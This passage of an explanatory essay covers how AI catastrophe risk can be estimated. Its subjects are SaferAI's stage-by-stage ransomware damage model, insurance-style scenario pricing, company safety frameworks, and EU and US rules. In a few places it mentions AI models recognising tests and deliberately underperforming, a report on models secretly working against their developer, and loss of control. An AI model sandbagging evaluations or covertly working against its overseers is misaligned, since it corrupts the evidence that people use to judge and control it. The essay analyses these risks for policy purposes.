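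Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable", which is too strong for events such as bank failures or plane crashes. The tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied had only 380 questions, but AI forecasters can answer far more questions than people can, and somebody could write thousands about rare events for them.

Testing forecasts of catastrophes would still take too many questions to be practical. Detecting a floor of one in 10,000 would take about a billion shared questions, or 108,000 if all of them concerned events rarer than that. The events would also have to resemble the catastrophe closely enough that skill at forecasting them implied skill at forecasting it.

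## Estimating risks from advanced AI

If nobody can test forecasts of an AI catastrophe, the alternative is to build an estimate from the probabilities of the individual failures that could lead to one. Rasmussen's team did this for reactors that had never melted down, using failure rates for pumps and valves. For AI, most of the equivalent data are missing.

### Which data are missing

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so there is no accident rate. A clean record normally gives an upper limit on the risk through the rule of three. But that rule assumes the risk is the same in every trial, and developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so years of safe use of weaker systems set hardly any limit on the danger from a stronger one.

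Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give several reasons why the gap is hard to fill. An engineer who designs a valve knows what each part is for, but AI developers have no blueprint for predicting what a system will do, because a training procedure adjusts its billions or trillions of numbers until the results improve. Researchers can interpret parts of these networks but cannot yet use this to predict how a whole system will behave in a new situation. They can test a system in a laboratory, but it may act differently with real users or alongside other AI systems. It may also recognise a test and perform below its ability, which would make every estimate based on the tests too low at once.

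Other data exist, but outsiders cannot see them. Developers hold the models and the usage records, but their monitoring has gaps, so even they do not know everything their systems do. Criminals do not publish their failed attacks, and companies they have robbed often keep quiet to protect their reputation. In Rubin's terms, such reports are missing not at random.

Developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, but Touzet and colleagues argue that a score is only an input to a risk estimate. For example, an AI that is good at finding flaws in software does harm only if criminals get hold of it, choose a target that has not fixed its flaws, and manage to do damage once inside.

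### From a test score to a sum of money

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), the French non-profit SaferAI and researchers elsewhere describe a six-step method for estimating harm from the score.

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method can give hundreds of possible cyberattacks, so the analysts keep a few that are realistic and in which AI is likely to help.
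2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is broken down further, into the stages of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics and past cases.
4. Choose a test of AI ability that bears on each factor.
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if the attackers had an AI that could solve the test's problems up to a given difficulty.
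6. Draw a value for each factor at random from the experts' ranges, combine the values, and repeat many thousands of times. The results form a range for the yearly damage.

Once the experts have linked scores to factors, anyone can enter a new model's score and get a new estimate. The link is still the experts' judgement, because nobody has measured how much more often a gang succeeds when its AI can solve one more problem.

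### One gang's attack, stage by stage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. In the one it describes most fully, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that the firm has not updated. The group copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom for unlocking the files and keeping the copies private.

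Murray and colleagues count the groups by starting from a rough total of 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with software supplied by larger gangs. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. Forty per cent of those attack firms of this kind, leaving 80. Forty per cent of the 80 both copy and encrypt the data, leaving 32, and 29 per cent of the 32 get in through software flaws, leaving about ten.

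The paper estimates the number of attacks per group in three ways. The hours that ten people can work suggest 150 a year, past successes suggest 350, and the income needed to keep a group together suggests 400. Its final estimate is 200, which gives most weight to the first figure.

An attack succeeds only if every stage does. The table shows the estimates for a world without AI.

| Stage | Best estimate | Range |
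|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running hostile code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a 6.4 per cent chance of success. A successful attack costs the firm about $0.8 million, of which $650,000 is for recovery. The rest is the average ransom, on the assumption that 30 per cent of firms pay and that those pay $550,000. The yearly damage is therefore

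10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

or 128 successful attacks a year.

Murray and colleagues compared this with what is known about ransoms. Their figures imply that each group takes $2.1 million a year. If everyone in the trade earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. A firm that traces cryptocurrency payments put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The comparison is reassuring about the ransoms, but it doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the damage, or the effect of AI. To check whether its reviewers were paying attention, the team also falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

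The best estimates are very uncertain. If every factor were at the low end of its range, the damage would be about $29,000 a year, and if every factor were at the high end, it would be about $16 billion. Both are very unlikely if the errors are independent, since some estimates will be too high and others too low. In simulations that allow for this, the damage ranges from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year with the best AI models of October 2025, and the distribution peaks at about $103 million. With an AI that could solve all the test problems, the damage ranges from $30 million to $2.9 billion a year.

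The $102 million figure is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million figure is the most common result in a set of simulations. The average of those simulations is much higher because a few results are enormous. Subtracting one figure from the other would therefore wrongly suggest that AI adds only $1 million. A fair comparison would simulate both worlds and compare the averages.

### Who made the estimates

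The simulated ranges came from an AI model. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to help with the ransomware scenario. They asked each expert for 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. This was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. They also had it estimate the ransomware scenario so that they could compare its results with the human experts' estimates.

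The imaginary experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the real experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these differences, so the real experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total damage could be more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The real experts were not always careful. One gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

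In two of the nine scenarios, the expected damage fell when the attackers had the AI of late 2025. The imaginary experts reasoned that clumsy AI tools might slow skilled hackers down. But Murray and colleagues noticed that these experts had given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ranges for the world without AI. Such ranges can lower the average by leaving out rare, enormous losses.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the ransomware range would settle few decisions anyway. A government that would act on expected damage above $5 million a year could do so if it trusted the imaginary experts, but for one with a threshold of $100 million, the risk is not estimable. The range also describes average yearly damage, not how bad a single year could be, and the team accepts that it probably underestimates harms caused mostly by a few huge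 events.

They expect comparisons to be more useful than totals, for example by showing defenders which stage of an attack AI makes easiest. Comparisons were also the most valuable part of the Reactor Safety Study. So far the pattern across stages differs between scenarios, but estimates that are too high for every stage could still rank the stages correctly.

### Why they started with cyberattacks

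Murray and colleagues chose cyberattacks because AI is already making them worse and because they are relatively easy to quantify. Statistics exist on attacks without AI, their stages are well known, and most of the harm can be counted in money. *Loss of control*, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them, has none of these advantages. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, calls it "by definition unprecedented". The method's third step also makes no sense for loss of control, since without AI there is nothing to lose control of.

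Murray and colleagues nevertheless expect the method to work for loss of control, because such a scenario also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They have not tested this, and SaferAI has since taken a more qualitative approach to the subject. That seems wise, because analysts would have to invent the stages of a loss of control, whereas investigators have watched ransomware gangs go through the same stages hundreds of times. The estimate would then depend on how many versions the analysts thought of. A story with ten steps, each with an even chance of happening, has a probability of about one in 1,000. If there are 700 such stories and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about one half. An analyst who works out one story in detail and omits the other 699 may wrongly conclude that the danger is negligible.

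Critics doubt that even the risk from cyberattacks is as easy to estimate as it looks. Physics determines how a stuck valve in a reactor leads to a melted core, but criminals try harder when attacks become more profitable. If AI doubled the chance that an attack succeeds, and the extra profit attracted twice as many gangs, the damage would quadruple. Firms losing that much money would then spend more on defence, and AI could help them find their own flaws before criminals do. Each of these reactions might change the total more than any stage in the table, but the model treats its factors as largely independent and leaves out new defences.

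Some critics would therefore ask the experts directly how much damage a given AI will do in a year. They suspect that experts who agree about each stage but disagree about the total are disagreeing about how the stages fit together, which the organisers have already settled by choosing the model. Supporters of the method reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts who are asked a broad one may each be imagining a different attack. A single total also doesn't show people defending against attacks where to spend their money. A project could ask both kinds of question. A large gap between the two answers would show that the model had left out something the experts considered important.

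### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Murray and colleagues leave out attacks of a kind nobody has seen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem with AI. Knight's manufacturer knew that the new factory might fail, but with AI, the paper argues, analysts cannot even list the events that need probabilities, and tend to expect nothing worse than the worst event on record.

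Under one proposal, a team would regularly write detailed stories of AI disasters, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The two groups would work independently, which should keep a writer's enthusiasm for a story from influencing its estimated probability. Decision makers would combine the results, and the process would start again.

Carpenter and colleagues take their mathematical model from insurance. It adds up the losses from all the disasters in a period, so the expected yearly loss from any one kind of disaster is its yearly rate times its average cost. They sort disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first group. Suppose that past AI incidents cost $50 million a year, and that underwriters give a newly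 written disaster scenario one chance in 500 a year and a cost of $20 billion. The expected yearly loss rises by $40 million, to $90 million, which still leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm exaggerated fears, because an underwriter who has to price a scenario step by step may find it hardly plausible.

American terrorism insurance offers a precedent. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind direction.

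This method works well for estimating the cost of a disaster, but the insurers in this example were not asked how likely the disaster was. They could estimate the cost because they knew which buildings they had insured. An underwriter asked for the yearly probability of an AI disaster has no such list, and Keynes's doubts about the rates at Lloyd's apply fully. Describing the disaster in more detail makes its probability even harder to estimate. The chance that a bomb goes off at that corner at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so the underwriter has to price a wider class of attacks, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

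The stories may still be the most useful part of the proposal, because a ministry that reads about a disaster it had not considered can look for a cheap precaution without waiting for underwriters to estimate the risk.

### Company limits without numbers

The companies that build the most capable models mostly manage risk without estimating it. In their published safety frameworks, they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

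One criterion was whether a company defines its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is willing to accept. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their risks relative to their competitors', which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Under American aviation rules, by contrast, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

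SaferAI staff scored what companies had written rather than what they do, using criteria based on SaferAI's own ideas about risk management. Readers can still check the finding about risk tolerance by looking for a number in the frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated limit on risk still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot see what it is. This is a reason to state a numerical limit even while nobody can estimate the risk, though the limit would be hard to enforce.

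Anthropic applied a different kind of rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for making weapons. The company had not established that the model could substantially help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. But it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models, so it added the protections.

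Like the Basel Committee's price test, this rule places stricter requirements on a company when evidence is missing, but Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is good enough. The rule also determines only when to add safeguards, not how many. As models improve, there will be more and more dangers that companies can't rule out, and a rule that always applies doesn't help them choose between a small precaution and a halt.

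Companies have also begun to grade risks in words. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its models might secretly work against it, and called the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low but not completely negligible. Unlike the IPCC's "very unlikely", the phrase came without a range of probabilities. The arguments and test results behind the grade are more informative than the grade itself, which only describes what the company believes. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report with access to material that the public could not see. This kind of review allows an outsider to examine the unpublished evidence and object to the company's conclusions.

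### What governments ask for

The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the law. Signatories agree to analyse four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but they can do so in numbers, words or both. They must also send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents.

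The first of these duties will produce little new information, because a company can meet it by arguing carefully that the risk is low. The incident reports could be more useful. If companies file them consistently, officials will eventually be able to count incidents. The public will benefit less, since much of the material goes only to the AI Office.

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break.

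The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the published evidence. It warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It reports disagreement about how likely a loss of control is and does not settle on a probability. The report describes the evidence fairly and helps governments see what information they lack, but the experts had no power to make developers open their records.

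Outside auditors could have that access. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire such auditors by the end of the month and to set up internal safety teams, according to Reuters. A year earlier, Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks made no provision for an internal audit, so the agreement will be a real change if the companies carry it out.

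How much the auditors reveal will depend on what they may examine and whom they may tell. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own procedures will learn whether its paperwork is in order. An auditor who can pick records of the company's AI systems at random, including records the company did not flag, could estimate how often the systems misbehave, as the inspector did with 60 of the unreported deployments. The public would still learn little unless the auditor could publish the result. The agreement is voluntary, and the companies choose and pay their auditors. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to have been hired.
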